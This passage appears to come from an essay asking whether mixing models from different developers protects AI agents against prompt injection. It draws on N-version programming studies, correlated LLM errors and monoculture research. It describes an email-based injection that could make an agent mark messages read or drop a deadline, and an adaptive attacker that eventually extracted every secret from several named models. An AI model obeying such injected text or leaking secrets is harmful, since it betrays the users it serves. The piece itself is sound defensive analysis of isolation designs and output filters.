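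Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed together, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight versions failed together on two inputs. Versions from the two universities shared some faults, so recruiting programmers from different places had not prevented shared faults.

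Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They obtained 48 working versions from five coding tools in three programming languages. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Among pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 65% of same-tool pairs and 55% of different-tool pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, so changing tools made only a modest difference. Many versions made the same geometry mistake, using the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

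Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one version to 131 for a majority vote among three. However, one very poor version accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half the total. Without it, the average for a single version would have been about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that version. Where two of the three versions had the same fault, the majority vote gave the same wrong result.

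Programs can fail together without any contact between their authors, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the share of programs that fail on a particular input. The chance that two programs picked at random both fail on a random input is then

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The same applies to injections if θ is the chance that an attack hijacks a typical model. If every attack has a 1% chance against each model, two models both fail 0.01% of the time. If 2% of attacks have a 50% chance against each model and the rest never work, each model still fails 1% of the time on average, but both fail 0.5% of the time. Strong attacks alone can therefore make using different models less protective than expected, even if the models share no training.

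The comparison probably overstates the benefit of diversity, because the missile program received random inputs. An attacker looks for inputs on which models fail and can send a successful text repeatedly. Knight and Leveson concluded only that redundancy may help less than it would if the programs failed independently, not that it is useless.

### Correlated errors and monoculture

Language models also make correlated mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. This agreement was about two percentage points higher when the models came from the same company, and more than five points higher when accuracy was one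 standard deviation higher. Two accurate models from different companies could therefore agree more than two weaker ones from the same company.

Other studies found similar results. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two less capable models from one company. It concludes that adding providers "does not address the dominant driver" of such failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five models improved results by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently.

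If injections followed the same pattern, using several developers' models would protect less as models improved. The competitions provide only weak evidence of this. Attacks that broke GPT-5 succeeded more often on Opus 4.5 than attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, but the GPT-5 attacks may simply have been stronger. Also, agreeing on a wrong answer to a quiz question is quite different from obeying an instruction in an email.

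Algorithmic monoculture means that one algorithm makes all the decisions of a certain kind. The usual example is hiring, where every employer might reject an applicant whom the algorithm rates poorly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If each employer ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, partly because the models tended to rate the same applicants as suitable.

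Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the danger is overstated, but their argument about hiring does not apply to injections. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one whether employers use one algorithm or many. The number of hijackings is not fixed, and hijacking one agent does not protect another.

Their other argument is more useful to a defender. They accept that a varied set of algorithms can make better decisions than a single algorithm of similar quality, but note that one system combining the whole set could do at least as well. They are unsure whether this is practical in hiring. For agents, the equivalent choice is between dividing tasks among several models and requiring the models to agree on each task. One model's resistance protects against another's weakness only when the models must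 agree.

### Limiting what injected text can cause

To address transfer, Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that "constrain agent capabilities and isolate untrusted inputs from control flow", rather than a diversity of models. In such designs, outside text should not decide which actions the agent takes. One example they cite is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. In CaMeL, a model that sees only the user's request writes the plan as a short program. Another model extracts information from outside text but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks the source of each piece of information, and checks it against security rules before any tool call.

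This design would stop part of the email attack described at the start. The user asks for urgent messages, so the plan is to fetch the mail, find the urgent messages and summarize them. The attacker's message cannot add a step that marks another message as read, because the plan was complete before any model opened the mail. But it might still cause the reading model to leave the deadline out of the summary. The design limits which actions an injection can cause, but doesn't guarantee that the agent's answer is right.

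A simpler safeguard is to check the agent's output with ordinary code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all eventually leaked every secret, though Claude took longer, so changing developers only delayed the leaks. A filter in the application's code that checked each response before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are an easy case because the programmer knows exactly what must not get out. It is harder to write code that checks whether the user wanted a payment made or an appointment deleted.

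Neither safeguard depends on how well attacks transfer, since an injection that hijacks every model still has to get past the same software. But they make agents less flexible. An agent that must fix its plan before reading anything cannot carry out a request such as "do what my manager's email asks", because the instructions it needs are in the text it is not supposed to obey.
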